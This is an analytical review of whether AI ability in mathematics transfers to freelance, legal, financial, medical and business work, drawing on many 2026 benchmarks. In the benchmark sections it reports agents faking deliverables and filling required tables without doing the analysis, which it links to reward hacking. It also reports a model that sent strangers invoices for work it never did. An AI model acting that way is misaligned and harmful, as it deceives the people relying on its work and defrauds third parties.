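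These differences are small compared with the overall rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the highest overall score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress. OpenAI's o1 scored 143 in December 2024, so GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of it in both fields.

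That looks like a strong general factor, but mathematics and software engineering are both easy to check, so the comparison doesn't test whether skill extends to other work. The index also can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields, because Epoch AI scales each field's version to rise at the same overall pace. The two scores could rise together even if AI improved twice as fast in mathematics as in software engineering for several years.

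Newer results outside mathematics vary more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores from November, when Claude Fable 5.2 led a coding benchmark with 69.9%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business workflows, Gemini came first with 53.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, GPT-6 Astra passes only 4.8% of attempts, while the much less prominent Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8%.

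The models rank in different orders on different tests, by more than chance would explain, so a single factor can't determine every score, and more specific skills must matter too. These skills matter most in comparisons between the best models released around the same time, because their overall ability is similar. If two models were released two years apart, the newer one is likely to be better at nearly everything.

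### Why correlation does not prove transfer

Models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at other things, but this could happen even if training in one subject doesn't improve performance in another. Suppose a company trains its first model on 1,000 mathematics tasks and 1,000 accounting tasks, then doubles both numbers for each of the next two models. Each model is better than the last at both subjects, so the two sets of scores are almost perfectly correlated. Yet the mathematics training may not have improved the accounting scores at all. If the company stopped training on accounting, the accounting scores might stop rising.

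Real models differ in many ways at once. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra came from changes to its initial training on text, its reinforcement learning and its alignment, the effort to make a model behave as intended. The model set records in mathematics, computer use and professional work, but outsiders can't tell which change helped which skill. After the release, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long office projects, even though it presented its work less well.

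The faster progress since reasoning models arrived is ambiguous in the same way. The highest score among models without this kind of reasoning rose by 6 points a year, less than half as fast. If training on checkable tasks improved ability in general, it would produce this difference. But AI companies also spent more and trained on more kinds of task over the same period, and many of the benchmarks in the index are easy to check.

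A skill that appears without explicit training is better evidence. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. It also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

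This is probably transfer, but not necessarily from mathematics. The model may have trained on other robot tasks or become better at interpreting images. GPT-6 Astra's record in mathematics did not give it a similar advantage. A program can also easily check whether a simulated object is in the right place, so the result doesn't show that skill can spread from checkable work to work that requires judgement.

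### Wang: intelligence is no longer the obstacle

Alexandr Wang of Meta makes the most optimistic case for rapid progress in other fields. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes the precedent for his argument. In December 2024, o3 began to solve the hardest problems on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Wang thought these problems required more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need day to day. Models still couldn't do those people's jobs, because they lacked knowledge of each field, context and practical skills. Over the next two years, developers reduced these weaknesses, and AI became good at coding and computer security.

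Wang expects the same after models prove the Riemann hypothesis, but on a larger scale. He says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Plumbing here means the infrastructure that lets a model do practical work, such as connections to a company's files and software. He considers AI research less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so he concludes that models will be intelligent enough to automate all AI research.

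The precedent is real, but it doesn't prove his point. Programs can check much of the work in coding and hacking, so developers could train models on those tasks directly. Progress there doesn't show that mathematical ability carried over, or that the remaining gaps will close as quickly in fields where programs can't check the work.

Wang also assumes that an AI that can do one task must be intelligent enough for any task that people find easier. GPT-6 Astra's results on tax work show how misleading the human ranking of difficulty can be. Thousands of accountants can do such work, but almost none of them could solve a research problem in mathematics. Wang could reply that the model lacks know-how rather than intelligence. That may be right, but his claim is then hard to test unless he also says how much training the model should need to acquire the know-how.

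### Hanson: ability has many dimensions

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI trained to an extraordinary level in mathematics and coding would learn most other jobs much faster as a result. He agrees that people who are best at mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well, and that a country could sensibly use mathematics to select people for those jobs. But he thinks this is because they have better brains, not because mathematics taught them a few general tricks. He guesses that an AI with those skills would still take decades to spread through most of the economy.

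A correlation between people's skill at mathematics and at management doesn't show that learning mathematics improves management, because a common cause can make someone good at both. For AI, that cause might be a larger model or better training text. AI companies could improve either one, so progress on other work need not be slow even if skill at mathematics doesn't carry over.

Yin and colleagues happened to run a small test of Hanson's claim about learning speed. They gave chat training to a model that had already trained on mathematics with a verifier. If mathematics had made the model a better learner, it should have scored higher than a model that received only the chat training. It scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (80.3% compared with 79.4%) but much lower on AlpacaEval (48.8% compared with 61.2%).

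That supports Hanson, though only for a small model trained on mathematics for a few hours. Other results from the same experiment count against an extreme version of his view, in which each skill is completely separate. Training on mathematics alone greatly improved coding and produced a large part of the possible gain in conversation. GPT-6 Astra's gain on office projects also suggests that AI is improving at more than mathematics and coding, whatever the cause.

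Hanson also points to the job market and AI companies' revenue, where he sees little sign that AI is helping much with most jobs. But organisations can be slow to use a capable system, so this is weak evidence about what AI can learn.

### Yudkowsky: the methods extend to anything testable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, makes a narrower claim about skills but draws a more alarming conclusion. After the Riemann proof, he argued in remarks quoted by thezvi that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to news that a company had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't enough for a weapon, though the same process might soon enrich it further.

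On this view, developers can apply the same training to any chemistry task that has a reliable test, so a model doesn't need to become a good chemist by studying mathematics. AI's progress in both hacking and mathematics fits this view well, as does AlphaProof's improvement through practice with Lean. The training experiments don't count against it, because its prediction doesn't depend on skill transferring between fields.

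Its weakness is that it doesn't make clear which work we can "definitely test." In AI research, for example, a researcher can test in minutes whether a change makes a program run faster. But finding out whether an idea improves the largest models may take a costly training run, which a model can't repeat thousands of times for practice. Decisions about which experiments to run are even harder to grade. The Riemann proof is also a reason for caution, because Alpöge chose the direction that Claude followed. The methods could therefore speed up much of AI research without automating all of it, which would still be enough to make Yudkowsky's concern serious.

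Yudkowsky's claim about methods is consistent with AI improving either quickly or slowly at work that nobody can test reliably, such as strategy or good writing, so we can't use it to predict progress there.

### Amodei: broader training generalises

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects models trained with reinforcement learning to generalise more as the range of training tasks widens, as language models did when their training text became more varied. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalls that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text, which did not make it much better at predicting other kinds. Language models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages. Reinforcement learning likewise started with mathematics contests and moved on to code, and AI companies are now adding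 many other tasks.

Amodei's argument implies that narrow training, such as training on mathematics alone, should generalise poorly. He includes subjective rewards, such as people's judgements of an answer, as well as the objective ones used for mathematics and code.

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on a wider range of tasks improved conversation much more when the reward measured something beyond a correct final answer. Replacing mathematics with questions from many subjects raised the AlpacaEval score only from 29.9% to 35.1% with a verifier, but from 34.3% to 47.8% with a reward model. Chat prompts raised the reward model's result to 61.2%. If this also holds for large models, adding more checkable subjects won't be enough, and companies will need good ways to judge work that can't be checked this way.

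Drawing loosely on the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Patel objected that a system that could learn as people do would not need specially built training tasks for Excel, PowerPoint and web browsers. Current AI systems' need for such tasks suggests that they lack some central part of human learning.

Amodei acknowledged that models need far more examples than people, who never see trillions of words. He called this a puzzle but thought it probably wouldn't matter. In his view, a model's training falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, since evolution gives people a head start before they learn anything. He added that a trained model can adapt quickly to new material in a prompt of up to a million tokens. An office worker's knowledge of clients and colleagues might fit into such a prompt, and a model could then learn part of the job without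 more training. But reading about a job is not the same as practising it, and experiments so far haven't tested either one on work that lasts for weeks.

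## How well does AI do other professional work?

Researchers have tested AI on many kinds of paid work, such as designing a ring, analysing a bank's accounts and diagnosing a patient. AI does some work outside mathematics and hacking well, but its results vary widely. In November 2026 the best AI agent matched professionals on 41% of a set of freelance projects, up from 2.5% in October 2025. In law and finance, the best scores range from almost zero to about two thirds, depending on the test. In a study of medical diagnosis, AI was right about twice as often as general doctors.

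### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the tests closest to ordinary paid work. It contains 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version the professional delivered. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000.

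An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI must meet both conditions to succeed, and a nearly finished project gets no credit. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

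| Date | Best agent | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra holds records in mathematics but succeeds on half as many of these projects as Fable 5.2. Fable's score more than doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2, so claims about how far AI lags in this kind of work can go out of date within months.

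Some of the improvement comes from better tools. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent behind the July results had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second agent approved it or the budget was spent. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, not far below the median price of the human work.

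In 2025, many failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some projects had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The agents succeeded mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and interactive charts.

By July the failures were often harder to spot. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's design looked convincing at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed.

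Such fakes make it difficult to replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. At least 65% of the projects it accepted were therefore not good enough. Using this judge in training would encourage reward hacking.

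The results also differ from those in hacking, where the UK's AI Security Institute measures AI by how long a task would take an expert. On the RLI, AI is no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. It can produce some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but it fails at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

The RLI's comparison favors people. Professionals score 100% by design because their own finished projects are the standard, and nobody measured how often a freelancer fails on a new brief. But each project is the work of one competent professional, so even a perfect score would not show that AI is superhuman. The RLI also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves talking to clients or colleagues.

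### Office documents

At almost the same time, AI did much better on GDPval, an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports the first results, from September 2025, on 220 tasks. Experts from each occupation compared AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good or better 47.6% of the time.

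The best agent scored 2.5% on the RLI in October because the RLI's tasks differ from GDPval's. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. RLI projects take people more than twice as long on average as those in earlier comparable tests, and involve many more types of file. Appearance may also have helped Claude Opus 4.1 win some of GDPval's comparisons, since it was especially good at formatting documents and laying out slides.

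Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of GDPval, which rates models on an Elo scale. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra's work should win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task, not because it is less capable. It took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45. This result compares two models with each other, so it doesn't update the 2025 comparison with professionals.

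Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents, which tests banking, consulting and legal work. They expected higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but concluded that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Employees often have to work out what needs doing before anyone can write a brief.

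### Tasks from 55 fields

The widest test of this kind is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 experts helped turn their past projects, which had taken them days or weeks, into 1,490 tasks. The tasks cover 55 fields, from law and finance to game design and brain imaging. In July 2026, OpenAI used the exam as the main outside test of GPT-5.6.

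Unlike the RLI, the test relies mostly on programs for grading. They grade about 93% of the kinds of task, and AI judges answer narrow questions about the rest. In one task, the agent plans the path of a machine tool that cuts a part. If the tool would collide with something in a simulation, the agent scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares points on the surface of the finished part with the correct shape:

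score = 0.7 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.3 × (share of points within 2 mm)

If 60% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 90% are within 2 mm, the score is 0.69. The agent passes only if it gets full credit.

In June the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the 38 hardest. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) gives 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, published the newest results in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, four tasks ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

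The newer version has a different set of 122 tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the new set, almost the same as on the old one, so most of the later rise is probably real. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit is 77.4%, so many of its failed attempts must have been partly right.

One task in the original version shows how an agent can produce the right kind of file without doing the work. The agent received nine chest X-rays, each with two doctors' markings of a partly collapsed lung, and had to choose the better marking for each. It filled in all the required tables in the correct format but studied only a few of the images. For the others, it relied on the coordinates of the markings and rules of thumb. It scored 0.33.

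Scores also varied by field. In June, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50–55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Some of these averages are based on very little evidence, because the current version has only two tasks each in law and education.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a preliminary study from MIT, suggests that AI is improving steadily in many occupations at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. Progress on the RLI, which includes videos and 3D models, has been less smooth.

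### Law and finance

A legal or financial analysis is hard to grade because there is rarely a simple answer key. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to create tasks from public documents, such as company filings. One agent writes an analysis based on quoted evidence. Another must reach the same conclusions from the same evidence, without seeing the analysis, before an agent writes the question and a list of what a correct answer must contain. Finance specialists reviewed 186 of the 1,000 finance tasks and found that 93.5% needed no substantial correction.

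One task concerns the bank SouthState, which increased its reserve for bad loans by 33% between December 2024 and June 2025. The AI must judge whether this shows that the bank's loans had become riskier. The increase alone doesn't show this, because total loans grew by 39% over the same period, so the reserve fell from 1.37% of loans to 1.31%. To pass, an answer must include eight specific facts and conclusions and avoid seven serious errors.

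Grok 4.6 did best of six models on the finance tasks, passing 66.4%, while the lowest-scoring model passed 19.4%. In law, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.0% of the tasks and Grok 4.6 passed 64.5%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not tested. AI judges graded the answers, but they agreed with human reviewers on 96.7% of the individual points in a sample of 60 answers.

Other tests in the same fields give much lower scores. On Snorkel AI's SnorkelFinance test, the best listed result is 25.1%, again by Grok 4.6. Snorkel AI's best listed result in law is 46.0%, by Gemini 4 Argon. On MBABench, a set of 101 tasks in building financial models in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra leads with only 15.8%. These scores don't show how good AI is at finance overall, because the same model can pass two thirds of one set of tasks and a quarter of another.

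Strict grading can also make good work look poor. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the grading criteria but fully passed only 16.9% of the tasks, according to a reader's summary in Hacker News' *System Card*. Both figures can describe the same work. If a task has 21 criteria and the model has an independent 92% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all is:

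0.92^21 ≈ 17%

Whether 92% or 17% is the more useful figure depends on which criteria the AI missed. A lawyer can quickly add a missing date to a memo, but a missed deadline or an invented precedent could lose the case.

The lowest scores come from the GDPx test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% overall and that nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI industry, built the test with 14 specialist data companies. Such companies can sell more training tasks if AI developers believe their models are weak in valuable fields.

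Kan and colleagues also wanted tasks that current models rarely solve. The zeros therefore show that AI still can't do some financial and legal tasks, but they don't measure how well it does typical work in those fields. Safety filters also lowered some models' overall scores by blocking answers in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is strong evidence that AI doesn't always lag in work that is hard to check. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

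| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The hard cases come from across medicine, which favours AI over generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. Beating generalists on these cases doesn't establish that the system beats the best specialist in each area. The journal has also published the cases, so a model might have seen some of them in training. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and AI's lead on them is harder to dismiss.

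A simulated case leaves out much of a doctor's job. Real patients may describe their symptoms vaguely or forget which medicines they take. A doctor can see that someone is struggling to breathe, feel a swollen abdomen, and return an hour later to see what has changed. Doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis, and they look after several patients at once. Some of these differences may also have held the physicians back, because they could not use skills they rely on every day.

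Diagnoses are also easier to check in the simulation than in a hospital, because each case has a known answer. The study is strong evidence that AI can choose useful questions and tests and reason well about the results. It would take a trial in real clinics to show that AI makes patients healthier.

### Different tasks in the same job

AI's performance varies as much within a job as between professions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for tasks that the company's own researchers handed to AI agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

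The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. Someone who knew only the average would trust the agents too little with monitoring and too much with writing this software.

The low score for code is surprising, because programs can test code. The reason may be that the new code has to work within a large and unusual system. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. The success rate will rise if researchers learn to assign only suitable tasks, even if the agents do not improve, and it may fall if researchers try more ambitious ones.

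### Guessing

An AI that sometimes fails is much more useful if it admits when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of them on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know.

The rates differ widely between leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

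Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the rest wrongly instead of declining, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. If the second does this for only 4% of the rest, it gives one or two wrong answers, or less than 3%. Users can rely on the second model's answers far more. But a low rate of wrong answers doesn't by itself make a model good, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

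In mathematics, a proof checker rejects wrong guesses, so they waste only time and money. Most offices have no such check. A manager may act on an invented figure in a confidently worded market report, and the error may not come to light for months. Chen and colleagues found unsupported facts or inferences in 85.9% of the failed finance answers, so unsupported claims are a common fault in professional work as well as in quizzes. Checking every claim would prevent the harm but could take up much of the time that AI saves.

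### What lies behind the low scores

| Field | Test | Human comparison | Leading or latest AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance design, media and data work | Remote Labor Index | Work that a professional delivered | 41.3% |
| Office documents in 44 occupations | GDPval | Blind comparison with a professional's work | 47.6% as good or better (2025) |
| 55 computer-based fields | Agents' Last Exam | No human score on the leaderboard | 45.9% |
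| Finance | VADE, SnorkelFinance, MBABench, GDPx | None | 66.4%, 25.1%, 15.8%, about 0% |
| Law | VADE, SnorkelLegal, Legal Agent Benchmark, GDPx | None | 66.0%, 46.0%, 16.9%, about 0% |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | None | 53.9% |
| Diagnosis | Microsoft's simulated cases | Generalists: 36% on hard cases, 47% on emergency cases | 83% and 80% |
| AI research | OpenAI's internal tasks of two to four hours | None | 46% |

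**File handling and tools** probably lower the scores most in design, video and spreadsheet work. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8% on MBABench using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but 7.9% in ChatGPT, so the tools doubled its score without changing its underlying ability. In Agents' Last Exam, a third of the public tasks call mainly for software with a graphical interface, but agents usually try to write a script instead.

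Sun and colleagues used AI to classify the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 on their test. A wrong strategy accounted for 30%, a lack of specialist knowledge for 25% and giving up too early for 17%. Wrong file formats and trouble with graphical interfaces accounted for only 14%.

Grading affects scores most in law, finance and business workflows. The Legal Agent Benchmark score is low because missing one criterion fails the whole task. Two versions of AutomationBench also give very different results. *ShellBench* (2026) describes the original as 600 workflows across 47 simulated apps, with company rules to follow and misleading records. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% in Anthropic's table but 69% on the version that Artificial Analysis runs. That 28-point gap is larger than most gaps between rival models.

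**Missing context** is a weaker explanation for these scores than it seems, because most test designers try to supply everything an agent needs. The freelancers who delivered the original RLI projects provided the briefs and files, and reviewers checked that these materials were sufficient. The most likely exceptions are OpenAI's internal tasks, where an agent may not know how the company's systems work, and a Snorkel test of insurance underwriting that deliberately provides incomplete evidence. The best model scores 30.5% on the Snorkel test. In real jobs, where nobody prepares the files in advance, missing context could hold AI back much more.

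Models can also score low because they haven't been trained on similar tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on successful solutions to 400 of their finance tasks. Its pass rate on new tasks of the same kind rose from 6.7% to 21.3%, though it still failed most of them. On a separate public finance test, its pass rate rose from 29.6% to 51.9%.

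## Which knowledge work has the strongest reasons to lag?

Public policy and long-term strategy have the strongest reasons to lag because they are hard to practise. Their results take years to appear, experts disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can go back and try a different plan. Managing people and running a business come next. Work with clear rules, such as preparing tax returns, has much weaker reasons to lag, although AI still scores badly on some tests of it. A model that does badly at office work because it lacks practice may improve as soon as developers build suitable training tasks.

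### Work that nobody can retry

In *Grant Sanderson*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview recorded before the Riemann proof, Patel and Sanderson discussed why real-world tasks fit poorly into AI training. Patel argues, much as Karpathy does, that a task suits training only if it is easy to repeat as well as easy to check. He calls repeatable tasks "grindable".

It's easy to check whether a model has bought something on a website, because the order either goes through or doesn't. But websites block bots, so a model can't practise a thousand checkouts at once, and building copies of every website takes a lot of labour. In programming, developers can copy an unfinished program hundreds of times and have the model add the same feature to each copy. Since every attempt starts from the same point, any difference in the results must come from what the model did. A model that trades shares or starts a company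 can't practise this way, because the market has changed by the next day.

Patel stressed that this was an outsider's theory. AI has since improved at computer use, his example of slow progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, so this obstacle did not hold AI back for long in work done entirely in software.

Learning by trial and error is harder when mistakes affect other people. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything in 72 hours. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but no company could let a model learn from thousands of mistakes like that.

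Litigation has the same problem. A lawyer usually argues a case at trial once, and nobody finds out whether a different argument would have won.

One answer is to copy the real situation into a simulation. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, makes such simulations, which it calls "digital clones", according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. A model can then face the same situation repeatedly, but it learns the right lesson only if the simulated customers react as real ones would.

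### Results that take years

Luck makes slow results even harder to learn from. Suppose a new pricing strategy raises a company's average profit by $1,000 a month, while chance moves each month's profit up or down by about $10,000. If the company tries the old and new strategies for n months each, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

10,000 × √(2/n)

The $1,000 gain reaches twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when n is 800. The company would need 67 years of results for each strategy, which a simulator could produce in minutes.

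According to Sanderson, mathematicians took about a century to agree on the value of the ideas behind group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. In the 18th century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied how an expression's value changes when its variables swap places, hoping to solve harder equations. Évariste Galois developed this work into the beginnings of group theory, but reviewers rejected his papers. If a model had been rewarded based on those reviewers' opinions, it would have learned to avoid one of the most useful ideas in mathematics.

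*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests how well models handle delayed results. An agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. It can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer this from sales, cancellations and social media. A poor decision may not cost it customers until weeks later. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, and only in their best runs. No model did as well as a program that followed fixed rules.

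That program's success shows that it was possible to run the simulated company. However, the test has no human score, and newer models may do better.

### Long projects

Hidden and changing conditions seem to be harder for AI than a long series of decisions. In *StoreBench* (2026), models run a simulated online store for 365 days, with up to twelve operations a day. Four of the seven models scored about 0.97, near the top of the scale, compared with 0.76 for a reference strategy. Two of the four, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had lost to fixed rules in *CEO-Bench*, which has competitors, changing tastes and economic cycles. *StoreBench* has no planned shocks, but the two tests also differ in other ways, which limits the comparison.

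A long project gives a single false belief more time to do damage. In four of nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly claimed that a background program was running the store, then waited instead of working. Its score averaged about 0.1 in those attempts and 0.8 in the others.

Memory is a related difficulty. *YC-Bench* (2026) shows an agent only the last 20 turns of a year-long business simulation but provides a file for notes. Agents that don't write down which clients have cheated them repeat expensive mistakes that good notes can prevent.

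An AI may not be able to learn a skill from notes alone. Patel has doubted that an AI could turn colleagues' feedback into its own practice tasks flexibly enough to learn a job. In a 2025 comment thread on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, a reader replied that such training could be similar to how people learn at work. Neither had evidence from a test of an AI learning a job over months.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

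An experienced employee may know which client hates phone calls or which manager really makes the decisions, but a model can't learn this from published text. The Indian Express notes that the internet holds only a small fraction of human knowledge and comparatively little about what happens in the physical world.

New employees don't know an organisation's habits either, so this obstacle doesn't put AI behind them at first. They learn those habits by watching colleagues and asking questions. An AI could learn much of this from emails and recordings of meetings, perhaps faster. But some of it never comes up in writing or in meetings, and employees may be more careful about what they say if they know an AI is listening. There is little direct evidence on how much this matters, because most tests give the AI all the files it needs.

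### Experts who disagree about quality

Two economists can agree about what a tax cut would do and still disagree about whether it is a good idea, because one cares more about growth and the other about equality. More data would not settle their disagreement. A model trained on one economist's ratings would learn that economist's priorities.

AI is also a poor judge of literary writing. Sanderson thought a model could usually tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but not a good student essay from something people would choose to read. He suspected that models even rate less insightful writing more highly. If developers used such a model as the judge in training, they would reward essays that merely look accomplished.

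Patel added that clumsy code can still run perfectly, but the reader of an essay sees every sentence. Sanderson also believed that good writers make an unpredictable choice at the right moment. That is difficult for a system that learned to write by predicting the most likely next word.

Disagreement about what is best is less of an obstacle when people agree about what is bad. Most editors would reject the same confused paragraph even if they prefer different novelists, so training can remove common faults before anyone agrees on what the best writing is. Disagreement also makes it hard to prove that AI is worse than the best people, since people may not agree on who the best are.

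### Work that depends on how people react

Good writing requires a sense of what the reader is thinking. Patel described an experiment in which Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get AI to write good flashcards. They gave detailed instructions to the best closed model and used reinforcement learning on open ones, but still couldn't get good cards. Patel said this was because a writer must imagine what the reader will be thinking when they see the card three months later. Sanderson suggested that people do this by using their own minds as a model of someone else's. An AI works too differently from a person to model readers this way.

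Even so, Patel often asks a language model to explain what people have written, because he finds its explanations clearer. AI is therefore already good at explaining known ideas to a reader who can ask questions. The case for a lag is stronger for writing that must offer original insight.

Teaching also depends on understanding another person's mind. Sanderson said that an excellent teacher can take a student's unusual approach and show where it would be useful. He found that language models were more likely to praise a question and then answer it as asked. But teaching produces faster feedback than strategy. A tutoring company could try two explanations of fractions on thousands of children and test the children a week later, although it would take much longer to learn which children still enjoyed mathematics.

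Negotiation may lag because the other side reacts to every move, and a tactic that works on a language model may fail with a person who feels insulted or remembers last year's deal. Models can practise bargaining against each other, much as chess programs practise against themselves. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and KPMG, AI agents run six coffee businesses that trade with one another for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one roaster, and a single background model runs the other five firms. The leading models sold their coffee at higher prices, and the best one also bought its supplies far more cheaply.

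AI models have had difficulty winning over real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and couldn't contact strangers to sell its products.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
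| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little, though it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. But few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours, and nobody tested human founders with the same money and rules. The result is evidence that AI can't yet run a business reliably by itself, but it doesn't show that AI is far behind a good founder.

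### Physical experiments

An AI can suggest a thousand experiments in an hour, but cells take days to grow. A laboratory that runs 100 two-week experiments at a time gets about 2,600 results a year. At that rate, it would need about 30,000 years to produce 80 million results, which is roughly the number of Lean statements AlphaProof had for practice.

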